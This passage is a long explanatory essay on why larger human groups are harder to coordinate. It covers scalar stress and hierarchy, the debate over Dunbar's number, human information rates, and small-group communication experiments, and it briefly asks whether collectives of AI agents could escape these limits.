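# Limits of scale in human groups: scalar stress, hierarchy, writing and bureaucracy, and whether AI collectives escape them

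## Why larger groups are harder to hold together

Groups of people that decide by talking become harder to hold together as they grow. Discussion takes longer, agreement gets rarer, and members leave or let a few others decide. This is partly because the number of relationships in a group rises much faster than the number of people. Yet people live in states of many millions. Archaeologists, psychologists, economists and biologists have each studied some of the things that make this possible, including nested kin groups, ritual, ranked officials, written records and bureaucracy. A newer question is whether large numbers of AI agents working together would have the same difficulty.

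The Council of the European Union, which brings together a minister from each member state to decide on laws and policy, is a modern case. It can vote on many matters, but much of its work is still discussion to find a text that everyone will accept. It began with six member states in the 1950s and had fifteen by 1999, when the Union expected to grow to between 25 and 30. In the Council of the EU's *Operation of the Council with an enlarged Union in prospect* (1999), a working party of officials warned that the Council, as then organised, had reached "the absolute limits of its effectiveness". They calculated that a summit of 30 heads of government would put 63 people around the table, or 93 if each leader brought two ministers.

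### Counting pairs

A group of n members contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each member can pair with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. Six people form 15 pairs, 15 form 105, 30 form 435 and 100 form 4,950. Going from 6 people to 100 therefore multiplies the membership by about 17 and the number of pairs by 330.

Some burdens of size grow more slowly. If each delegation speaks once for two minutes and nobody replies, a round of the table takes 12 minutes with six members and 54 minutes with today's 27. Even this growth, in proportion to membership, is enough of a problem that the Council of the EU's working methods rule out full rounds except in exceptional circumstances. If delegations also reply to one another, the total time grows more nearly in proportion to the number of pairs.

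The formula counts the possible exchanges in the whole group, though members may use only a few of them. Each member's own ties grow much more slowly, rising only from 5 to 99 when a group grows from 6 to 100. Which number matters depends on what members have to keep track of. A member who deals with each colleague separately has n−1 relationships to track, but one who must know where everybody stands towards everybody else, as a negotiator looking for consensus often must, has closer to the full count.

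### Scalar stress and four ways to relieve it

In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982), the archaeologist Gregory Johnson used the full count as an index of what he called scalar stress, the strain on decision-making that grows with the number of units that must communicate and agree. He suspected that the strain comes from limits on how much information one person can monitor and process. Extra members help at first because they bring knowledge and ideas, but they make decisions harder once there is more information than people can handle.

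Johnson drew this as a curve, with capacity set at 15 pairs, the load in a group of six. Below capacity, performance is the load divided by 15, so a group of four, with 6 pairs, scores 0.40. Above capacity, performance is 15 divided by the load, so a group of ten, with 45 pairs, scores 0.33. Johnson placed the peak at six based on laboratory results, so the curve illustrates his idea but is not evidence for that number. On the curve, performance declines gradually past the peak, so the size at which a group gives up on open discussion depends partly on how poor a decision its members will accept.

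The units in the definition can be groups as well as individual people. Johnson noticed that population predicts a society's organisation poorly unless the societies compared differ enormously in size. Across 24 societies, the largest with 20 million people, population and the number of kinds of political official correlated at about 0.9, but there was no correlation among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people. He proposed counting the parties to a decision instead. A basal unit is the smallest unit that takes part in a group decision as one party, such as an adult, a nuclear family or a clan. In the Council the basal unit is a member state, so Malta and Germany each count as one party.

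A group under scalar stress can split, which anthropologists call fission. When a group of 100 splits in half, each new group has 1,225 pairs of people, about a quarter as many as the original. Johnson judged that groups under this stress split much more often than they develop rulers. But people can leave only if they have somewhere to go, and splitting loses the advantages of size. A large camp of foragers can spare hunters for a chase that will probably fail, and its members gather more news about where food is.

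Another response is to make the basal units bigger. If 36 people try to agree in one meeting, they form 630 pairs. If they first reach agreement in six groups of six, and six spokespeople then meet, the seven meetings have 15 pairs each, or 105 in all. Johnson called this a sequential hierarchy, in which people reach consensus within small units and then among them, with no permanent rulers. This takes longer, since a proposal that emerges at the upper level may have to go back to the small groups for fresh discussion. The Council of the EU's rules of procedure (2024) contain a version of this, under which the member state that holds the presidency may ask delegations with similar positions to choose one spokesperson.

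Ranking cuts the links further, because one leader and 99 followers need only 99 connections and the followers need not agree among themselves. This is a simultaneous hierarchy, a standing chain of command in which a minority directs the majority. The hierarchy can be very slight. *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy*, a study of how group size favours leadership, cites Inuit whale hunters who had a single coach to coordinate the hunt. A leader with 99 direct subordinates is also overloaded, so large hierarchies add levels and keep the span of control, the number of people or units directly under one superior, fairly small. Johnson estimated that such a structure could hold roughly S × C^L people, where S is the size of the basal unit, C the span of control and L the number of levels. With families of five, a span of six and six levels, it could hold 233,280 people. Instructions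 and reports can also be lost or distorted at each added level, a problem known as control loss.

The remaining response is to store information outside people's heads. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert's *Social Scale and Collective Computation* treats writing, on anything from clay tablets to knotted cords, as part of collective computation, their term for how a group gathers, stores and combines information to reach decisions. It retells Thucydides' story of an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent home a letter instead of trusting messengers to repeat his words. A letter reduces what each person must remember and repeat, and its wording stays the same on the way, though it doesn't change the number of pairs. Johnson asked whether writing arose partly in response to control loss, but did not settle the question. He thought ritual might also help, since a ceremony that prescribes who does what leaves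 less to decide.

### Three different limits

Writers often mean different things by "the limit on group size". Some mean the number of relationships one person can maintain. Dunbar's number, the claimed limit of about 150 stable relationships first extrapolated from primate brains, is an example. Each person has a different circle of relationships, so a city of a million people who each know 150 others is consistent with Dunbar's number.

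Johnson's six is a limit on the number of parties that can reach consensus without a leader. How many people that covers depends on the basal unit, which may be a single adult or a whole clan.

A third quantity is the population of a polity, an independent political unit that can be anything from a village to an empire. Kohler and colleagues place a turning point at very roughly 23,000 to 48,000 people, in a model they call tentative. They suggest that around this size a polity may need better ways to handle information before it can grow much further.

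The figures 6, 150 and 50,000 could all be right at once, and treating them as rival answers to one question causes much confusion. A citizen of a polity of 50,000 might know 150 people and sit on a council of six. An egalitarian village of 300 does not refute Johnson unless its 300 inhabitants take part in decisions as separate parties. If the brain-based argument for 150 failed, that would not affect the experiments on small groups.

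### Failure to communicate and conflict of interest

The officials who examined the Council in 1999 feared the "sheer weight of numbers" and the growing variety of interests among the members. These are separate problems, although enlargement causes both.

Economists have a model that isolates the problem of coordination from that of conflicting interests. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. A team can still fail when one member does not know what another has seen or is about to do. Groves pointed out that a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest, whereas employees in a real organisation may pursue goals quite different from their employer's.

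The Council ran into the other problem, disagreement among its members, in December 2025. Twenty-six member states endorsed a text on EU enlargement, but Hungary vetoed it (European Western Balkans, 2025). The presidency issued conclusions instead of the Council as a whole (Council of the EU, 2025). Circulating the draft faster would not have helped, because Hungary objected to the text itself.

Conflict also increases with group size for a reason unrelated to the number of pairs. Suppose each member independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a proposal unacceptable, and everyone must consent. The proposal fails about 26 percent of the time with six members and about 75 percent of the time with 27, even if all members understand each other perfectly.

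Increasing bandwidth, the amount of information a member can send or take in per unit of time, can therefore fix only failures to communicate, and it may not fix every problem that looks like one. A member whose interests differ from the listener's has a reason to slant a report, and a faster channel carries slanted reports as readily as honest ones. Parties who know all the facts may also refuse a bargain because neither can trust the other to keep it.

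Much of the evidence on human groups does not separate communication load from conflict of interest. Johnson treated serious disputes among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa, as failures to reach consensus under a heavy communication load. But the disputes were mostly about unfair sharing of meat, improper gifts, laziness and stinginess, which seem at least as much like conflicts of interest. Dunbar, in *Managing the Stresses of Group-Living in the Transition to Village Life*, found that homicide rises with the size of the living group among hunter-gatherers but not among settled cultivators, and he linked the difference to institutions that manage tension. For firms, *Scaling Nonhierarchically* presents a model in which the number of managers depends on how much conflict arises within and between groups of workers. In that model, a company whose teams had little conflict could grow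 a great deal with few extra managers. Hierarchy tends to follow growth, but that alone does not show which of the two problems it relieves.

Integration here means the degree to which members of a group act on shared decisions and coordinate their actions with one another. It doesn't require shared interests, so an army of reluctant conscripts can be highly integrated. Shared interests don't guarantee it either, since people who all want cleaner air may not act together at all.

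### Could a society become an individual?

A few times in the history of life, groups have become so integrated that they turned into individuals in their own right. In a major evolutionary transition, as the term is used here, formerly independent units come to live and reproduce as parts of a larger individual, as cells do in an animal. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) notes that biologists also apply the term to new systems of inheritance, such as language. The two kinds of change often coincide, but they are separate processes.

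Stearns (2007) asks about humans in his title, *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*. The question arises because human cooperation resembles multicellular organisms in some ways. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) lists division of labour, communication, and dependence on one another for survival and reproduction as shared features. But ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* considers the transition incomplete because selection among individuals within groups continues.

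Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks the comparison fails for a more basic reason. Natural selection builds a new kind of individual when groups reproduce as groups, and societies typically do not. They also have no reproductive caste comparable to an ant colony's queens. He grants that people increasingly depend on one another, but this does not make societies reproduce as groups or give them a reproductive caste. His objection seems strong against the literal claim, but it leaves open how tightly a society could integrate without becoming an organism.

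According to the review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, individuality evolves to the extent that the parts share the same evolutionary interests. There was no conflict at the origin of multicellular life because the cells in each small cluster were clones.

### The question about AI

Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) raises the possibility of a transition that joins people with machines. A question that needs less biology is whether AI collectives could integrate more tightly than any human society has. These are groups of many AI agents, often copies of one model, that work on shared tasks or decisions. The agents can exchange information faster than people can talk and can share copied memory.

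The number of pairs rises with group size in the same way for AI agents as for people, so whether AI collectives escape the limit depends partly on how much each agent can handle. Suppose an agent could handle a hundred times the load that a person can. If strain depends on the number of pairs in the whole group, as Johnson assumed, the largest comfortable group without a leader grows only from 6 to about 55. If it depends on each member's own ties, the group grows to about 500. Neither estimate is very informative if the agents have different aims. Copies of one model share an origin, as cloned cells do, but they may not share aims.

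The evidence comes from several kinds of work, each with its own limits. Brain and network studies measure how many relationships one person can maintain and provide little evidence about how groups decide. Laboratory experiments can vary group size while holding the task fixed, but only with small groups and short tasks. Camps and villages have real stakes, but their size, food supply and kinship all vary together. A formal model can show that a mechanism would work, but not that it operated in real groups. The seals, tablets and cords of early states preserve what officials recorded and much less of what people settled by talking. Statistical comparisons of hundreds of societies have the same gap, and they also depend on the judgements of the researchers who coded the data. Although experiments with AI agents bear most directly on whether AI collectives escape the limits of scale, an agent's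 failure may reflect the weakness of a particular model rather than any such limit.

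## Brain size, personal networks and the number 150

The claim that a person can keep up about 150 relationships began with the question of why primates have unusually large brains. Biologists disagree about whether the main reason is the difficulty of finding food or of living with others. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, argued for social life, a view known as the social brain hypothesis. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. He suggested that the number of neurons there limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once.

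### From monkeys to people

Dunbar took 36 genera of primates (a genus is a set of closely related species) and recorded two numbers for each. One was average group size. The other was the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two numbers. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the line as

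log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log C

where N is group size and C is the neocortex ratio. The line accounts for 76 percent of the variation among the genera. A human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres and the rest of the brain about 245, so C is 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.17, which is the logarithm of about 148. Dunbar's 95 percent limits ran from 100 to 231, and other measures of relative brain size gave him figures between 108 and 249.

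He used average group size because a primate group at its largest is usually unstable and about to split. He used "group" to mean the set of individuals that an animal knows through personal contact. Chimpanzees, for example, spend their days in small, changing parties but belong to a larger community whose members know each other.

No other primate has a neocortex ratio close to the human value of 4.1, which is about 50 percent above the next highest. Because the line is so steep, that difference multiplies the predicted group size by about four, from about 37 to 148. No primates fall between those two points on the line, so trusting the human prediction means assuming that the line stays straight and that a given amount of neocortex supports as many relationships in a species with language as in one without. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians frown on this kind of extrapolation and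 defended it as exploratory.

His own theory makes the assumption about language harder to accept. Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming, and species that live in larger groups spend more time on it. Dunbar calculated that people in groups of 150 would have to spend too much of the day grooming, and proposed that language evolved as a quicker way to bond, since a speaker can address several listeners at once (though conversations rarely include more than about four people). If language reduced the time a relationship takes that much, it could also have changed how many relationships a brain can handle. Dunbar could answer that language saves time but the neocortex still limits the number of relationships, but the primate data can't be used to test that.

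Dunbar then looked for human groups of the predicted size. Published counts for hunter-gatherers and for farmers who shift their plots fell into three levels: camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The nine middle-level groups with accurate counts averaged 148.4, very close to his prediction. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine groups is a small sample and Dunbar was checking whether any of the three levels fell within a target of 100 to 231. However, no average for a camp or a tribe fell within that range, which supports his case.

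### The reanalysis

In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with more data and newer methods. They had neocortex measurements for 71 species, brain and body weights for 142, and a separate set of brain volumes for 126.

A simple regression treats every species as independent evidence. But two closely related monkey species may have similar brain and group sizes only because they share an ancestor, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Lindenfors and colleagues used the primate family tree to allow for this in two ways. One was phylogenetic generalised least squares, which is ordinary line-fitting adjusted for how similar related species are expected to be. The other was Bayesian models, which produced a probability for each possible line instead of a single best one.

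The Bayesian models put average human group size between 69 and 109, and the least-squares models put it between 16 and 42. The 95 percent intervals were very wide, with bounds as low as 2 people and as high as 520 across the main analyses. The model the researchers thought closest to Dunbar's original hypothesis gave 69, with an interval from 4 to 292. One supplementary analysis gave 134, close to Dunbar's figure, but its interval ran from 7 to 583. The researchers concluded that naming any one number is futile.

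They also objected that people quote the number as a maximum, although the regression estimates an average. The top of the interval would be a better choice for a maximum, and in almost every model it is far above 150.

The reanalysis undermines the idea that we can infer a specific human group size from primate brains. It doesn't show that 150 is wrong, because an interval from 4 to 292 includes 150 along with most other sizes that anyone has proposed.

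In *Dunbar's Number*, the anthropologists Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon doubt that neocortex size determines human group size at all. In a passage that Lindenfors and colleagues quote, they complain that Dunbar leaves out the cultural practices and social structures that people develop to make up for their limitations.

### Dunbar's reply, and the answer to it

Dunbar objected mainly to the regression method. Ordinary least squares assumes that the values on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contain no error. If they do contain error, the fitted line is too flat, and because humans sit at the far right of the graph, it predicts too small a group for them. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for error on both axes. In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, Dunbar (2021) says that least squares gives 71 and his method gives 158 on the same data. In a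 longer reply, *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, the figures are 82 and 132.

The longer reply adds that primates fall into four "grades", each with its own line, and that a single line through all of them is again too flat. For the grade that contains apes and humans, Dunbar gets 152, close to the average of 154 in 24 samples of real human groups and networks. This agreement is weaker than it appears. The graph has only four ape genera, and four points can easily lie near a line by luck. The line for this grade also seems to have been fitted with humans included, since Dunbar lists a separate equation for apes alone, and such a line will naturally give a value near the human one. The apes-only equation gives about 140.

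Dunbar also thought that Lindenfors and colleagues had calculated the wrong kind of interval. Theirs gives the range in which a new observation might fall. He wanted the narrower interval for the average, arguing that he was predicting the mean size of human groups, not their spread. But every point in his regression is already the mean for a whole genus, so the scatter of the points shows how far a genus can stray from the line, and humans might stray too. The wider interval therefore seems right. On Dunbar's own least-squares line, it runs from 26 to 246.

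Lindenfors and colleagues replied in The Conversation that reduced major axis regression over-corrects, and that they had reached the same conclusion with other methods. The slope of such a line depends on how widely brain sizes and group sizes each vary, not on how closely the two are related, so noisy data can produce a very steep line. When they applied Dunbar's method to their own data, they got 290 (interval 226 to 372), and 404 for monkeys and apes alone. They gave these figures to show how badly the approach works, not as better estimates.

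| Source | Method and data | Estimated group size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar in 1993 | Reduced major axis, 36 genera | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex and rest of brain, 71 species | 69 | 4–292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex ratio, 71 species | 109 | 5–520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Phylogenetic least squares, neocortex and rest of brain, 71 species | 16 | 2–128 |
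| Lindenfors and colleagues | Phylogenetic least squares, neocortex ratio, 71 species | 42 | 5–336 |
| Dunbar, replying | Least squares, apes and humans only | 152 | 100–228 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

Dunbar may well be right that least squares gives too low a figure. But his preferred method gives 132, 148, 158, 290 or 404 depending on the data, and its interval in the larger dataset excludes 150.

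A later manuscript, *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, in which Dunbar cites his own work from 2025, has the same problem. It compares primates' group sizes with the size of their neocortex relative to their whole brain. In a least-squares fit, relative neocortex size accounts for under 10 percent of the variation in group size. With a correlation that weak, a reduced major axis line is more than three times as steep as a least-squares line. Dunbar again finds four grades, with average groups of 35, 17, 9 and 3. He sorted the animals into grades by their distance above or below the line, so it isn't surprising that group size differs between grades.

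The social brain hypothesis has better support than the number 150. In *The social brain hypothesis*, a short review, Dunbar (2024) counts more than 50 published analyses and says that all but five found that brain size predicts group size. Lindenfors and colleagues reply that most of these replications reuse the same brain measurements, and that the correlation can disappear when researchers account for other aspects of primate life, such as diet. Dunbar responds that diet limits brain size, which in turn limits group size, so the two explanations do not compete. Even if he is right, the relationship among primates could be far too loose to give a specific number for humans.

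### Counting contacts

Dunbar's other defence relies on counts of people's contacts rather than on primate data. His 2024 review cites 23 studies of personal networks and communities, with a median sample of 5,457 people, and reports an average size of about 150. The evidence includes Christmas card lists, phone calls, Facebook and Twitter, online games, church congregations, military units, villages in the Domesday Book and Hutterite colonies that divide at around 150.

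A person's contacts also seem to form layers, each of which includes the ones inside it. A typical person has about 5 intimate friends, 15 people who are at least fairly close, 50 in the next layer and 150 meaningful relationships in all. Further layers contain about 500 acquaintances and perhaps 1,500 people whom the person can name. Each layer is roughly three times the size of the one before. Researchers using phone and online data usually find layers by ranking each person's contacts by how often they are in touch and looking for breaks in the ranking. Dunbar attributes the pattern to a trade-off between the time that different kinds of relationship take and the benefits they bring, so available time may limit the number of relationships as much as brain size does.

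This is better evidence than the regression, because it comes from people. But the studies do not all count the same thing. Dunbar insists that his number refers to relationships of some quality, not acquaintances. Yet the largest study he cites, with 61 million people and an average of 149, was an experiment on Facebook, where a "friend" may be someone the user met once. An average number of Facebook friends also depends on how long people have used the site and what it encourages them to do. The layers are also easy to match. Their expected sizes are 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500, so every group between 5 and 1,500 is within a factor of about 1.8 of one of them, and a group of 90 or 250 can pass as a rough match for 150. The layers would be more convincing if researchers predicted which one a group should match before measuring it, or showed that sizes between the layers are rare.

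Network size also varies a good deal. The averages in Dunbar's 24 samples range from 72 to 250, and he reports that individual networks vary with age, gender, personality and circumstances. Lindenfors and colleagues cite other researchers who found quite different averages. By Dunbar's count, more than 20 brain-imaging studies have found that people with larger networks tend to have larger brain regions for managing social life. Those studies suggest that the brain plays some part in network size, but the correlation doesn't show that there is a limit of 150, and keeping up many friendships might itself affect the brain.

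The contact studies all measure ties per person, not the possible size of a society. If everyone has 150 ties, one person could be two steps away from as many as 22,000 others, though shared friends will reduce that number. A village of 150 people who all know each other differs from a city-dweller's 150 contacts, who may never meet each other, but Dunbar's lists of evidence include both.

The number 150 is an estimate of a person's whole social network, but the Swedish tax agency applied it to work alone. Lindenfors and colleagues write that the agency restructured its offices to stay within 150 people, and remark that this seems to assume the employees have no friends or family outside work. In Dunbar's account, the agency instead arranged for each tax officer to deal with only 150 clients.

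### Bits per second

Researchers have also measured more directly how fast people can send and use information. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among 32 equally likely options takes 5 bits, and choosing among 256 takes 8. The French research agency CNRS explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* that guessing the next syllable takes about 5 to 8 bits in the languages its researchers and their colleagues compared.

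Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They calculated each reader's speed in syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. Separately, they used large collections of written text to estimate the bits per syllable in each language, which they defined as

ID = −Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / p(x)]

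Here p(x,y) is how often syllable y follows syllable x within a word, and p(x) is how often x occurs. A syllable carries few bits if the previous one makes it easy to guess. The information rate is the number of bits per syllable times the number of syllables per second.

Bits per syllable ranged from 4.8 in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese, and individual readers ranged from 4.3 to 9.1 syllables per second. People speak more slowly in languages with more bits per syllable, so the rate in bits per second varies less than either of these measures. The average was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5. Coupé and colleagues suggest that pressures on both speakers and listeners keep languages near this rate.

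Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole conveys only about 10 bits per second. They work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, illustrates this with typing, where pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

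A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Memory feats, which don't depend on finger speed, give similar rates. One champion memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so this is 65 bits, or 12 per second. Another memorised a shuffled pack of cards, which is 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second, of which behaviour uses about one part in a hundred million.

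Zheng and Meister's own table lists speech at 39 bits per second. Much of the apparent contradiction between this figure and their lower estimate comes from how much context each calculation allows for. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it in the same word. Listeners who know the language and the topic can guess far more, so each syllable gives them less new information. When Zheng and Meister apply their 1 bit per character to English narration at 160 words a minute, they get 13 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports that Bergey and DeDeo also get about 13 when they measure words instead of sounds.

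Even so, 10 bits per second is a loose average. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table run from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. Xie and Alanwar (2026) collect many of the same figures in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and consider them accurate to about a factor of ten. Several of the rates also come from record holders, so most people would score lower on those tasks.

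Researchers also disagree about whether to count unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little. Kittens raised among vertical stripes, for example, would need only about 2 bits to learn which angles are common. Their argument does not address Sauerbrei's point about controlling the body. His objection matters less for group decisions, because members contribute to them through what they say and choose.

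Converting bits per second into a number of relationships would require knowing how many bits it takes to keep up a friendship, which none of these studies measures. The rates do bear on whether better technology could let people handle more relationships. Elon Musk has argued that fingers are too slow and that a brain implant would allow faster communication with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, because the bottleneck is in thinking rather than in the fingers.

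They also stress that people think about one thing at a time and can follow only one conversation in a noisy room. In a one-hour meeting of 30 people who take equal turns, each person speaks for 2 minutes and listens for 58. Two minutes of speech carries about 4,700 bits by Coupé and colleagues' measure, or 1,600 at 13 bits per second. If the same people split into six groups of five, each can speak for 12 minutes, but nobody hears the other five conversations.

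## Experiments with small groups

Splitting a meeting of 30 people into smaller groups gives everyone more time to speak but doesn't guarantee better decisions. Experimenters can test the effect on decisions by giving the same task to groups of different sizes, or by keeping the size fixed and changing who can communicate with whom.

### The threshold near six

Johnson took his figure of six from experiments in which groups of about 2 to 20 people solved problems, particularly a series of studies he cites from Cummings, Huber and Arendt (1974). In groups smaller than six, decisions improved as the group grew, and groups without a leader sometimes did better than groups with one. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. Above six, leaderless groups had more trouble reaching consensus, and their members were less satisfied with the group's performance.

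The leadership result fits Johnson's explanation less well than the other results do. If leaders emerge because open discussion overloads people, they should be at least as common in groups of eight or ten as in groups of six. Johnson noted that people can hold only about seven items in immediate memory, but a colleague in a discussion is quite different from an item on a list, so the similarity between that limit and the group-size threshold doesn't show that memory causes the threshold.

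Johnson's performance curve is based on a formula, not measurements, and it predicts the performance of very small groups poorly. It gives one person a score of zero because one person forms no pairs, yet people can solve problems alone. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) tested groups of two to five on a code-breaking puzzle. Groups of three, four and five all needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, but these three group sizes did not differ from each other. Johnson's curve predicts a score of 0.67 for five people and only 0.20 for three.

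### How many people fit in one conversation

People can follow only one speaker at a time, which also limits the size of a conversation. Dunbar put this limit at about four people. The website Conversational Leadership, whose author runs discussion events, recommends three or four people and at most five. In larger groups, one or two people tend to dominate, or the conversation splits into two or three. The encyclopedia entry *Group Size* says that spontaneous back-and-forth conversation is easy with up to five or six. The website's and encyclopedia's figures are rules of thumb, not experimental results, but they are close enough to Johnson's six to suggest that his threshold may partly reflect this limit on conversation.

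If taking turns is what limits large groups, they should do better when everyone can contribute at once. In *The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* (1995), larger groups working by computer outperformed smaller ones. The average contribution per member rose with group size when members were varied and fell when they were similar. But people can list ideas without agreeing on anything, so this experiment doesn't test whether reaching agreement causes the strain, as Johnson thought.

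### Circles, chains and wheels

In the late 1940s, researchers at MIT kept group size fixed and varied the channels of communication. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table, where they could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. Each member had a card showing five of six symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. Every member had to learn which symbol it was.

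Leavitt created four patterns by blocking some of the slots. In the circle, each member could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link cut, and the Y was a chain that forked at one end. In the wheel, four members could write only to a fifth at the hub. Five groups used each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
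| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Whatever the pattern, n people need at least 2(n−1) messages for this task. Collecting the information in one place takes n−1 messages, and sending out the answer takes another n−1. Five people therefore need at least 8 messages, and a hundred people need at least 198, although they form 4,950 pairs. So the number of messages doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of pairs, provided that members agree on a route for the information and the person in the middle can handle the messages.

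The wheel groups usually found such a route by the fourth or fifth trial. The circle groups never settled on one, and their members mostly sent messages until an answer arrived or they could work it out. The circle could have been faster, since it can finish in three rounds of messages, while the hub of a wheel must write four separate answers after collecting the information. But nobody in the circle was in a natural position to organise this. All 23 wheel members who named a leader chose the person at the hub, while the circle members who named one spread their choices across all five positions. Where people sat caused leadership to emerge in groups of five, just below Johnson's threshold.

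Times varied so much within each pattern that the wheel was reliably faster than the circle only when Leavitt compared each group's fastest trial. The wheel also depended heavily on the person at its hub. In one group, that person mistook the incoming information for answers and passed it on as such, which greatly raised the wheel's average number of errors. Circle members made the most errors but corrected 61 percent of them, a higher share than in any other pattern. They also enjoyed their jobs more than wheel members did, although people in central positions were generally the most satisfied.

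### Tall and flat organisations

Carzo and Yanouzas (1969) compared flat and tall versions of a larger organisation. As Johnson describes the experiment, each organisation had 15 members. In the flat version, one executive directed the other 14. The tall version had four levels, and everyone above the bottom level directed two people. The tall organisations performed significantly better.

Both versions have 14 links between superiors and subordinates, so the total number of links cannot explain the result. The load on the busiest person might explain it, because the flat organisation's executive has 14 links and nobody in the tall one has more than three. On the other hand, seven of the 15 people in the tall organisation are managers, compared with one in the flat organisation. The experiment compared only spans of 2 and 14, so it can't show whether a span of 6, which Johnson found to be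 typical of real organisations, would have worked better than either.

*Business Gaming for Organizational Research*, by contrast, reports that a simpler structure worked better than the more complex hierarchy that the researchers had designed for the task. Firms of about 15 people made products from punched cards and competed in a shared market, and only a third of each firm was allowed to meet face to face. The result comes from only the first three competitions, but it is a reason not to assume that extra levels of hierarchy help with every kind of work.

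### Copying good solutions

Members of a group can also work separately and copy each other's successes, which requires no joint decision. More links between members spread a good solution faster, but they can also lead everyone to adopt the same decent solution early and stop looking for a better one. Researchers call a network efficient if information spreads through it quickly.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Efficient networks did better, even on the kind of problem that earlier research had suggested would favour slower ones. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite in a data science competition, where groups with inefficient networks outperformed efficient ones in every trial, both on their best solution and on the average quality of members'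 solutions.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer a possible explanation based on simulations. Efficient networks do better when members copy the most common solution among their contacts, but inefficient networks do better when members copy the most successful person, presumably because everyone in an efficient network soon imitates the same person. Timing may also matter. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?*, a fully connected network beats a chain on both best and average results if members collaborate for at least one round before copying.

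Groups have a reason besides overload to limit communication, because even members who could follow everything might explore more ideas if they heard about each other's progress later.

### When extra members help

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups are more useful on harder problems. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". The researchers could make the task harder without changing its nature. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

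Everyone worked alone in the first round, then 197 groups of three and 237 individuals worked on new versions of the task. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. For comparison, the researchers also drew sets of three people from the 237 individuals and took one person's result from each set, such as the result of whoever had been fastest in the first round. If a real group beats the best of three separate people, the advantage must come from working together and not just from having more people.

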